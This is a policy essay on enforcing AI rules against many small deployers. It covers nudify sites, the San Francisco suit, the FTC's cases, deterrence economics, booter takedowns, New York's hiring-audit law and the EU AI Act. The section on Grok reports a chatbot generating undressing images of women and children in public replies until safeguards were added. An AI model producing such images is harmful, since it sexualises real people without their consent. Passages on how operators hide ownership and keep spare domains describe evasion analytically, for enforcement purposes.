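# Enforcing the law when AI harm comes from thousands of small deployers

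## Who the small deployers are and what they depend on

A few large laboratories train general AI models, and a far larger number of small firms and individuals build products on them, such as chatbots, photo editors, and tools that rank job applicants. Anyone who offers such a product to people or uses it on them is a deployer, though the EU's AI Act defines the term more narrowly. Some deployers are well known. The rest form a long tail of minor operations that together do much of the harm.

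An agency that can win a case against one large company cannot bring thousands of cases against two-person firms, some of which will change their names before they are served. It can still act against the deployers, one at a time or through general rules that bind them all, or it can press the companies they rely on to withhold services. These include card networks, app stores, web hosts and the makers of the models. Authorities tried both approaches on spam and illegal robocalls long before anyone tried them on AI.

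### From model to victim

Nudify tools are the best-documented AI case. These websites, apps and bots use AI to turn ordinary photos of real people into fake nude or sexual images of them. Their supply chain looks much like that of any other small AI product.

A deployer starts with an image model that somebody else trained, and can get one in two ways. It can buy access from a provider that runs the model on its own or rented servers. Every request then passes through the provider, which can close the account. Or the deployer can use an open-weight model, whose files anybody can download and run without the maker's involvement. Nudify tools typically run on open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, according to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research charity in London. But outsiders can seldom tell which model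 a particular site uses. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) sorted the technologies behind nudified images into eleven kinds, from training data to payment processors. They note that nudify sites advertise their use of generative AI without naming the model, and they know of no study that has traced the sites to specific models.

Next the deployer needs somewhere to run the product. Cloud companies rent out the computers, hosts keep the website online, and other firms supply the domain name and the sign-in button. Most of these suppliers are mainstream companies. Lakatos, an investigative researcher, led a 2025 review of 85 nudify sites for the publication Indicator and found that their suppliers included Amazon, Cloudflare and Google. ISD found no sign that the infrastructure companies in its own sample knew what they were serving.

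A deployer may contribute little more than a web page, a price list, and some decisions about what the tool will refuse to do. Nudify sites set few such limits. Of the sites on its list, ISD could reach 163 from the United Kingdom, where the law requires robust age checks for pornography. Two verified that a visitor was over 18, 61 asked the visitor to click "yes", and 100 did not ask at all.

Small deployers also need users to find their products. ISD attributes 52% of visits to the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026 to people who went directly to the address, 25% to unpaid search results and 16% to links on other websites. Social media brought under 4% and display advertising under 3%. These last two shares probably understate the role of social media and advertising, since someone who first sees a site in an ad may type the address the next time. Deployers who sell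 phone apps reach users through the app store.

Deployers that charge users also depend on payment services, which take the customer's card or cryptocurrency and pass on the proceeds. A nudify site, for example, usually gives away one to five pictures, then sells credits at 10 to 50 cents a picture or a subscription at $10 to $20 a month. Payment services, model providers, hosts, search engines and app stores are all intermediaries, meaning companies whose services a deployer needs to build, reach users or get paid.

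The chain ends with the user, who uploads a photograph, and the person in the photograph, who has dealt with none of these companies. In a Save the Children survey of young people in Spain, which Lakatos cites, one in five respondents said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them while they were still a minor. Enforcement is harder because the user is not the victim. In most trades, the authorities hear about a business when cheated customers complain, demand refunds or sue, but a nudify site's customers got what they paid for and have little reason to complain.

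### Evasive and ordinary deployers

A nudify site is a clear example of an evasive deployer, one whose business is the harm itself and who expects to avoid enforcement. ISD tried to find out who was behind the sites on its list. The public registration record hides the owner's name for 80% of them, which proves little by itself because plenty of lawful sites do the same. The company records are better evidence. ISD could identify only 14 corporate entities across the whole sample, in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and none had a registration in a single country with transparent ownership. The company behind one of the busiest sites is registered in both Belize and England, where it gives a residential address in Norwich. Its terms of service specify Estonian law, and it uses separate entities to take customers' money and to provide the service.

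Evasive deployers also keep spare domains. Among 28 sites that ISD examined closely, shared icons, servers and contact addresses pointed to at least a dozen groups of domains under common control. ISD thinks operators do this partly to market different sites to different tastes and partly to protect themselves against losing any one address. Regulators use the term "displacement" for activity that moves to another supplier, name or country after enforcement.

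An ordinary deployer runs a lawful business and breaks rules through ignorance, carelessness or cost-cutting. Suppose a family firm with three garden centres gets 400 applications for ten seasonal jobs and subscribes to an AI tool that ranks them. The vendor may have built the tool on a third company's model. If the ranking pushes down older applicants, only the garden centre firm has dealt with the people harmed, and it may not know how the ranking works. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers to the parties in the AI industry, would place the vendor among the "application deployers" and the employer among the "end users". Both are deployers in the broad sense, because both put the product to work on real people, and a regulator who wants the ranking fixed may need to reach both.

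Two friends might give a rented language model the manner of a counsellor and sell it by the month. The user is the person at risk, and the harm can be grave. Curl and Rozenshtein describe lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI in which parents allege that a chatbot contributed to a child's suicide. Those companies are large, but two friends can sell the same kind of product with nobody employed to watch for a user in crisis. They may also be breaking a law they have never heard of, since Illinois banned AI therapy chatbots in August 2025.

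The quickest way to tell ordinary deployers from evasive ones is to ask what would remain of the business if it obeyed the law. The garden centre would still sell plants, the counselling app might survive in a more modest form, and the nudify site would have nothing left to sell. So a warning letter or a clear rule can be enough for an ordinary deployer, who has a name, an address and a trade to protect, while an evasive deployer carries on despite the same letter.

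Some products sit in between. Articles that list the "best" undressing tools also recommend general photo editors, clothes-changing apps and face-swap apps that lack safeguards. The makers of these products may or may not know why their traffic is rising, and outsiders can't tell which from the product alone.

### How large one tail is

ISD's survey is the fullest count of the nudify trade. In March 2026 its researchers searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", followed the links they found, added links from social media posts, and checked each candidate by hand. They found 181 websites. SimilarWeb, a company that models web traffic, estimates that the sites drew an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, with over 9 million going to the largest site.

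That total misses some users of these tools and overcounts others. SimilarWeb had no data for 21 of the sites, and the search could not find sites that search engines do not list. The total also leaves out phone apps and bots on the messaging service Telegram; ISD found at least 36 such bots. However, adding up each site's unique visitors counts a person who tries five sites five times. ISD also included face-swap and image-editing sites that will produce sexual images of real people if asked, and some of their visitors presumably came for something else.

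Estimates of traffic to nudify sites depend heavily on which sites are counted. Indicator (2025) reported that ten of the top nudify sites it tracks had just over 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. ISD's ten busiest had 161 million visits in the three months from December, or about 54 million a month. Two months of growth cannot explain a fivefold gap. The two lists probably hold different sites, so anyone quoting a size for this market should say whose list it is based on.

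Growth estimates need the same caution. In 2023 the research firm Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors in one month across 34 providers, and ISD takes the rise to 40 million as a sign of a bigger market. ISD is probably right, but it searched more widely and found five times as many sites, so part of the rise must come from the wider search.

Lakatos estimated the trade's turnover at about $36 million a year, a figure that Ding and colleagues repeat. No operator publishes accounts, so the estimate rests on a manual review of 85 sites and data from third-party platforms, and it covers only websites. The average is about $420,000 a site, but the market is very uneven. The largest site in ISD's data gets more than a fifth of all visitors, and one operator claims to have paid over $2.6 million to affiliates, outsiders who earn up to 40% of what the customers they bring in spend. If the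 claim is true, affiliates alone have brought that operator at least $6.5 million in sales. The market therefore consists of a few large sites and well over a hundred small ones, some of which share owners.

### Whether the tail is growing

The need to write software used to limit who could become a deployer. Coding tools that turn a plain-English description into a working app have weakened that limit, and app store counts give a rough measure of the effect. The Information, using data from the research firm Sensor Tower, reported that the yearly number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025, to nearly 600,000. TechSpot (2026) reported almost 560,000 more in the first six months of 2026, with 235,800 in the first quarter and therefore, by subtraction, about 324,000 in the second. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release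 Year* counts fewer apps but also shows a jump in 2025, with 424,000 new apps in 2023, 448,000 in 2024 and 557,000 in 2025.

The number of people making apps also seems to be growing, though the evidence is thinner than for the number of apps, which can rise simply because existing developers publish more. Naavik, which analyses the games industry, compared first-time publishers of mobile games with those that had released another game in the previous year. Between March 2025 and February 2026, the number of first-time publishers grew by 21% on iOS and 82% on Android, while the number of established publishers fell by 7% on iOS and grew by 17% on Android. TechSpot attributes the App Store surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience.

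The increase in new apps has brought little increase in use. Downloads rose by only 2% in the first half of 2026 (Mendes, 2026, *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at Apple's and Google's stores, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. New apps had increased since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store but very little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months had not gone up in any of the four, and the share of apps that never find even a modest audience had risen. They also followed more than 100,000 developers and found that AI tools raised the number of code changes they made by 180% but the number of finished releases by only 30%. People still have to review, finish and publish what the AI writes.

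These figures count people publishing software, which is only a stand-in for the number of AI deployers. A to-do list made with an AI coding tool contains no AI, so its author is not a deployer. Store counts also miss everything on the open web, including the 181 nudify sites. Still, a newcomer who can publish a shopping app in an afternoon can also put a counselling persona on a rented model. The number of deployers matters to an enforcer even when each has few users, because every case takes work and a nudify tool with thirty users in one school can do a great deal of damage there.

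### When the source is one large company

In late December 2025 the problem came from a large deployer, not the many small ones. Users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs with requests that Grok, the chatbot built into the network by Elon Musk's company xAI, undress them or put them in a bikini. Grok posted the results publicly in the replies. Some of the pictures showed children. Ding and colleagues cite a rate of over 6,700 images an hour. Using keywords, ISD counted more than 428,000 posts asking for changes to a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them from the two weeks or so up to 11 January. That count covers requests and does not measure how many pictures Grok made.

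On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. This did little, because people could still use the same model for free through Grok's website and app. On 14 January the company added safeguards against undressing edits, and according to ISD, Grok appears to have stopped complying with requests for them. ISD still counted over 33,000 posts making these requests in February and over 15,000 in March. Britain's communications and data protection regulators opened parallel investigations, and NBC News reported in April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

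A single company had done this at a scale that few nudify sites could match, and stopping most of it took about three weeks. Regulators, journalists and Apple all knew whom to call, and the company could change the model, the chatbot and the network where the pictures appeared because it controlled all three. No one has similar control over the 181 websites. Most of their operators cannot be named, and their models may be on machines the operators rent themselves.

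## Taking deployers to court one at a time

When a legislature bans a product, it usually leaves prosecutors and regulators to find the sellers and take them to court. If there are many small sellers, they will never get to most of them. How much that matters depends on each seller's expected loss, which economists calculate by multiplying the chance of being penalized by the size of the penalty.

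### The arithmetic of deterrence

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) that breaking a law pays when the gain exceeds the probability of punishment times the penalty. If a violation brings in $10,000 and carries a one-in-ten chance of a $50,000 fine, the expected fine is $5,000, so the violation is profitable. Becker concluded that a government short of staff can deter violations as well with large fines on a few offenders as with small fines on many, because raising a fine costs almost nothing while catching more offenders costs money.

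The economist Steven Shavell described the limit of raising penalties in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $50,000 loses the same amount to a $200,000 judgment as to a $20 million one, so the larger penalty does not deter them any more. They also have too little reason to take care or buy insurance, because the victims bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof.

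In this invented example, 1,000 deployers each make $30,000 a year by breaking a rule. The regulator can bring 20 cases a year and wins them all, so each deployer has a 2% chance of a penalty each year. The table gives the expected yearly cost of breaking the rule for a deployer who can pay the whole penalty and for one who has only $50,000. Breaking the rule is no longer profitable once that cost reaches $30,000.

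| Cases a year | Penalty | Expected cost if the deployer can pay in full | Expected cost if the deployer has $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $200,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 | $1,500,000 | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| 150 | $200,000 | $30,000 | $7,500 |
| 600 | $200,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 |

If a deployer can afford a large penalty, the regulator can make the expected penalty match the gain from breaking the rule by raising the penalty to $1.5 million or by bringing 150 cases a year. If the deployer has only $50,000, raising the penalty doesn't help because the regulator can't collect more than that, and it would need to bring 600 cases a year, thirty times what it can manage. If the deployer keeps less than $30,000 where a court can reach it, breaking the rule is profitable even when the regulator sues all 1,000 deployers.

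The same 20 cases can be enough to deter an ordinary deployer. Suppose the garden centre firm saves $3,000 a year by not checking how its hiring tool treats older applicants. Checking the tool is cheaper, because a 2% chance of a $200,000 penalty costs the firm $4,000 a year on average, and a court can seize its land and stock if it doesn't pay.

A deployer's odds of a penalty also depend on how many others are breaking the rule. If only 30 of the 1,000 deployers were still breaking it, 20 cases a year would give each of them a two-in-three chance of a penalty, which is enough to deter even those with $50,000. A regulator that got the number of violators down to about 30 could therefore keep it there without hiring anyone. Reducing the number that far is the hard part, and the calculation assumes that the regulator can find all 30.

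Prison avoids Shavell's limit because a person with no money can still lose years of freedom. In September 2026 a US court imposed the first sentence under the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent. The man got 15 years, but *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that his crimes included threats of violence and real as well as AI-generated images, so the deepfakes account for only part of the term. US courts can sometimes jail foreign operators too. A Ukrainian developer who ran an AI website for faking identity documents spent a year in an American jail before a Manhattan judge decided that was enough, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. But Becker's multiplication applies to prison as well, so a one-in-fifty chance of a 15-year sentence averages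 out to less than four months.

### One suit, from filing to collection

In August 2024, San Francisco's elected City Attorney, David Chiu, announced a suit against the owners of 16 nudify sites, which had drawn over 200 million visits in the first half of that year (*City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2024). His office sued on behalf of the people of California under state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography, and under the state's Unfair Competition Law. It asked the court to have the sites taken down, bar the owners from running similar ones, and impose civil penalties.

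A plaintiff first has to find out whom to sue. Nudified images have no marks that link them to a website, the chief deputy in the San Francisco city attorney's office told the Los Angeles Times for *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). A girl whose classmates pass round a fake nude of her therefore can't tell which company made it. The city attorney, David Chiu, started from the websites instead, but still did not know who owned many of them. *People of the State of California v. Sol Ecom, Et Al* (Tech Policy Press, 2024) lists a few companies and one man among the original defendants, together with 50 "Does", the placeholder American lawyers use for people they cannot yet name. The office filed an amended complaint with more of the names only in March 2025. Its investigators had traced the owners partly by contacting companies that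 provided the sites with search or payment services, Chiu told ABC7 News for *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. Without those companies' records, the case could have stalled.

The plaintiff must then deliver the court papers to each defendant. The San Francisco defendants' sites were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, according to Fortune (2024). Most countries where a defendant might live belong to the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty under which a government office in the defendant's country passes the papers on. This can take months, and the treaty does not apply at all when nobody knows the defendant's address. An operator who gives a false address can therefore delay a suit for a long time at no cost. In February 2026, a year and a half after his office filed the suit, Chiu said it had served eight defendants and was still trying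 to serve one (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*).

Many defendants who do receive the papers ignore them. The court can then enter a default judgment, but the plaintiff still has to prove its claims, which can be slow. In January 2013 California sued four linked Chinese textile companies for using pirated software to undercut competitors. The judge's opinion on the default, the Superior Court of California's *Memorandum Opinion Regarding Entry of Default Judgment and Default Prove Up Hearing* (2017), came four and a half years later, long enough for a nudify site to change its name dozens of times. California won $3.2 million, according to Legal Newsline's *California wins $3.2 million judgment against Chinese apparel company*.

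A plaintiff who wins a judgment still has to collect the money. If the defendant has no assets in the United States, the plaintiff has to ask a court where the assets are to enforce the American judgment, and courts in many countries refuse to collect another government's penalties. The defendant may also have spent the money or moved it to another company.

By February 2026 the San Francisco suit had produced two settlements, and Chiu expected default judgments against at least three more defendants. The only settlement with a published sum is with Briver LLC, which ran two sites. *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that Briver agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites. If Lakatos's estimate of the trade's turnover is right, nudify sites together take in that much in about a day.

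The office did better at closing sites. Ten had gone offline or become unreachable from California by June 2025, and 11 by February 2026. The office says domain registrars and registries, which sell and administer web addresses, helped take them down. Chiu said only that the 11 had shut "at least in California", so some may still be open elsewhere. A month after he gave that figure, ISD found 181 nudify sites.

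The closures did not visibly shrink the trade. Traffic to the leading sites that Indicator tracks had risen slightly by October 2025. One of the best-known tools had 1.98 million visits to its main address that month, more than twice its monthly average for the six months to May. Some of those visitors may have come from the closed sites, but the traffic counts don't show where they came from. Chiu told Mantzarlis he was surprised that nobody had pursued the sites before and that he wanted others to take responsibility. In July 2026 he sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google (TechSpot, *San Francisco warns Apple and Google*, 2026).

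### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, has pursued AI sellers who deceive their own customers. On 25 September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024), a law firm's briefing, describes four of them as deceptive-marketing cases that would be unremarkable without the connection to AI. One of the four was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to tell past subscribers about the service's limits, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Announces Crackdown on Deceptive AI Claims, Schemes* (2024). The other three were against businesses that sold online shops that were supposed to earn money by themselves. The fifth case, against the writing tool Rytr, ended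 in an order that the FTC later set aside.

Werner (2024) reported in an August 2025 update to *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* that the operators of two of the three shop schemes had accepted permanent bans on marketing business opportunities. They also had to hand over assets for their customers, who had allegedly lost more than $35 million. The FTC permanently shut down the third scheme in July 2025.

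At least four more cases followed, all of them settled by March 2026. Everything PR News' *What Is Operation AI Comply?*, last updated in October 2026, gives the outcomes:

- Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, paid nothing but had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.
- Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that on general text it was right 53% of the time.
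- Growth Cave, a business-opportunity scheme that cost customers nearly $50 million, accepted judgments totalling $48.6 million, which the FTC partly suspended because the defendants could not pay in full.
- Air AI, which sold conversational AI tools with promises about earnings, accepted a judgment of $18 million.

Air AI is a clear case of Shavell's problem. The FTC suspended most of the judgment because neither the company nor its operators could pay it. They have to hand over $50,000, less than 0.3% of the full judgment, according to the FTC. The FTC did make it harder for them to start again under another name, because it sued six linked companies and three individuals (FTC, 2025) and the settlement bans the operators from selling business opportunities.

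One way to collect more is to freeze a defendant's money before the defendant can move it. The FTC's *Preliminary Injunction as to Non-Stipulating Defendants* (2026) records that a federal court did this to a group of linked app companies in June 2026, at the FTC's request and without first hearing from them. Nothing in the order indicates that the case involved AI, but the method would work just as well against an AI seller whose money is in a bank that obeys American courts, though it would do little against a seller paid in cryptocurrency.

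The FTC has more leverage over an ordinary deployer, because a firm that wants to keep selling software under its own name has good reason to comply with an order. Workado, for example, had no large judgment to escape. Its order, described in Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, requires it to have and keep evidence for any accuracy claim, notify affected customers and report to the FTC every year for four years.

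Few cases are filed. DLA Piper (2026) counted three over deceptive AI marketing in the ten months or so from April 2025. If there were 1,000 offending sellers, nine cases in about two years would give each a chance of less than half a percent a year of facing one, and surely more than 1,000 firms make claims about AI. Most of the cases also concern cheated customers, but the victims of a nudify site or a hiring tool are not its customers.

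### What happened when police went after attacks for hire

No one has measured how the San Francisco suit or the FTC's cases affected the number of people harmed. The best evidence on that question comes from an older trade, the sale of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites known as booters sell these attacks by subscription, typically for $10 to $20 a month, often to teenagers trying to knock opponents out of an online game. Booters are small, numerous and illegal in most countries, and their operators can move to a new address in hours. Nudify sites charge about the same and can move as quickly.

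*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared police activity with two counts of attacks. Many booters send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the servers bombard the victim with much larger replies. The first count came from decoy servers that posed as badly configured ones and recorded which addresses were under attack, for five years from 2014. The second came from the running totals of attacks that booters advertise on their own sites, collected weekly from November 2017. Booters could have faked these totals, but the numbers passed statistical tests for fabrication and fell at the same times as the decoy counts.

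They then fitted a model to the weekly decoy counts from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the rising trend and the seasons, since attacks go up in school holidays. Wherever attacks fell significantly below the model's prediction, they estimated the size and length of the fall and looked for an event that matched it. They found five such falls, which are listed in all but the last row of the table below.

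| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A UK court sentences a young man over one booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the largest booter and arrest its alleged operators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of Mirai, software for launching attacks from hijacked devices, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
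| The FBI seizes 15 booter addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| UK police buy Google adverts warning that attacks are illegal, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth stopped, in the UK only | 7 or 8 months |

The researchers looked for falls in attacks first and then for their causes. This makes it easy to credit the police with a fall that had another cause, and the researchers are careful about that. Their interpretation is more convincing because the effects differed between countries. After the police seized the largest booter, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland but not in Russia, where operators and customers have less to fear from Western police. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

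The sentences had less effect than the seizures. The researchers' timeline marks six sentencings in the period they modelled, and only two coincided with a significant fall. Other events that may have disrupted the market happened around the time of the Mirai sentence, and its apparent effect varied a lot from country to country. The researchers conclude that publicity about sentences had no consistent effect. One study they cite found that revenue in online drug markets seemed to go up after widely reported sentences.

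Closing one booter moved customers to others within weeks. Closing many at once worked better, because customers had trouble finding a replacement and the remaining smaller booters could not always handle the extra demand. The December 2018 seizures shut two of the three largest services, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. The longest worldwide fall in attacks followed pressure on an intermediary, without a court case. An FBI agent telephoned the owner of a forum where booters advertised, and the owner removed the section that carried the adverts and banned them.

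The most surprising result came from adverts that Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show to people in the UK who searched for booters, warning them about the services. In 2017 attacks had been rising in both Britain and the United States, with slopes of 3.2 and 5.3 respectively. During the campaign the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues think the adverts reached newcomers before they had come to believe what booter customers tell each other, that the attacks are harmless and more or less legal. They do not think offenders were recalculating their risk, as in Becker's account of deterrence. The warnings went to buyers, though, and did nothing to the sellers. Police in other European countries later tried the same thing, with mixed results.

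Police went back to seizures on a larger scale, with less effect. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied an international operation that seized the addresses of 48 booters in December 2022, about half of those then running, and of 11 in May 2023. Of the first group, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 of the second group came back, usually within two days. Nine booters lost their addresses both times, and the second time they typically had a new one working within an hour of buying it. Booters had also begun to move out of reach, and the share of seized addresses registered in the United States fell from 88% to 69% between the two rounds.

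Worldwide attacks fell by 20% to 40% after the first round and recovered in about six weeks. The second round made almost no difference. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by the same researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that both rounds left two major booters unharmed.

The seizures did hurt the booters that returned. Their new addresses drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones, even though most of the names were nearly the same. Nudify sites may be vulnerable in the same way, because about half of the visits to the ten busiest come from people who go straight to an address they already know. The US Justice Department has begun to seize addresses here too, starting with sites that published fake nudes, as TechSpot reported in *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). A short lull also matters more here than it did with booters,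 because a game player who loses a connection gets it back in ten minutes, while a picture that would have been made during a six-week lull could have circulated for years.

### The case for suing anyway

Even if lawsuits cannot reach most deployers, they can, among other things, settle what the law means, which pressure on intermediaries cannot do. Few people had tested whether a nudify site breaks California's laws until San Francisco sued, and lawyers who spoke to the Daily Journal for *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) expected defendants to argue that the First Amendment protects what they do. A ruling on that point would guide every prosecutor and deployer in the state, including the many who will never be in court. No judge has had to decide the contested questions yet, because two defendants have settled and others have failed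 to appear. A suit that an operator contests would be worth more as a precedent than several easy wins.

Courts can also make offenders pay the people they harmed, which card networks and app stores cannot do. This has worked best for cheated customers, as in the FTC's shop cases, where there were assets to hand over. The $100,000 from Briver is a civil penalty and goes to the city. A woman who wants damages has to bring her own case, and she faces the same problem of finding out which site made the picture.

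Finally, a government can sue without a private company's permission. A host or payment firm may cut off a nudify site this year and lose interest the next. It may also cut off a lawful business by mistake, and the owner may not get the hearing and reasons that a defendant gets in court. San Francisco still relied on payment and search companies to find the operators and on registrars to close the sites, but Briver's owners are now under a court order. If they open another nudify site, the city can go back to the judge without proving its whole case again.

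## General duties on deployers: notices, audits and exemptions

A general duty binds every deployer from the day it takes effect, without anyone having to sue, whereas a lawsuit binds one defendant, usually after the harm. Such duties typically require deployers to put up a notice, test the tool or keep records, and the deployer, or a vendor it pays, does most of this work. Legislators write these duties with ordinary deployers in mind, and evasive ones ignore them, just as nearly all nudify sites ignore Britain's age-check law.

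### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers in the city that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calculates that an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year, but notes that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advert.

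The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of the group that the tool passes, divided by the share for the group with the highest pass rate. If a tool passes 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing the number. The audit also does not cover age, so it would miss the fault in a tool that ranks the garden centre's older applicants too low. Illinois, by contrast, has required notices and prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

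In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked everything the students found, then emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
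|---|---|---|---|
| With a vacancy in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without one | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The students could not see notices that employers send after someone applies. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

Some of the 95% of employers may not have been breaking the law. It covers a tool only if the tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. Two companies can therefore use identical software when only one of them needs an audit. An employer that has published nothing may use no such tool, think its tool falls outside the law, be waiting for an auditor, or be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call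 this "null compliance", and it prevents outsiders from counting the employers that break the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

Employers with bad audit results have a good reason not to publish them. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began, one employer had taken down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups. A rejected applicant can use a published ratio of 0.7 as evidence in a federal discrimination suit, which can cost the employer far more than the city's fine. The duty to publish is therefore most expensive for the employers with the worst tools, and they can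 avoid it by deciding that the law does not cover them.

The law did change some employers' behaviour. One told the researchers that it used screening tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes others that backed away from the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether this helped applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters were, and no law requires employers to publish information about that bias.

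### What the state's auditors found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants who don't know that software rejected them will not complain. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a software vendor's blog, reports that the department received two complaints in two years. At that rate, the chance of a penalty was close to zero, so its size hardly mattered.

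In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the city's 311 helpline 12 times about the law, and the helpline sent only three of the calls to the right place. They also rechecked 32 companies that the department had checked, and found at least 17 possible breaches where the department had found one.

The Comptroller's report describes the enforcement as "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's statement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, which is another case of null compliance.

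The department accepted most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They include staff training, written procedures, better handling of complaints and more reviews on the department's own initiative. The New York City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Better reviews of posted audits will catch sloppy employers but not those that use a tool and post nothing, because Local Law 144 gives the department no power to look for them.

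### Who owes what under the EU's AI Act

Local Law 144 puts every duty on the employer, although the vendor usually holds the code and the training data. The EU's AI Act divides the duties between them. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, in the Act's narrow sense, uses a system in its work. The vendor of the hiring tool is a provider and the garden centre is a deployer. The two friends who sell a counselling app are probably providers, because the app carries their name, even though someone else made the model inside it. A person who uses AI for purely private purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so a schoolboy's use of a nudify site is a matter for criminal law.

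Deployers of most AI systems have few duties. They must support their staff in learning about AI, but the EU softened this duty in 2026 so that no employer has to guarantee any level of knowledge. They must tell people when a system is reading their emotions. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, gives the example of a shop that must put up a sign because its cameras read customers' faces to choose adverts for them. Deployers must also label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Providers must make chatbots disclose that they are machines and put a machine-readable mark in generated images, sound and text.

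The Act requires more of deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes hiring tools. They must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, report serious problems, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that the system is being used. Public bodies, and a few private users such as lenders that score people's credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. The provider has the heavier work of managing risk, checking data, testing the system and documenting it.

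The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties and added a ban on nudify tools.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support for staff knowledge of AI | February 2025, in softer form since July 2026 |
| Deployers' notices and labels | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers' machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
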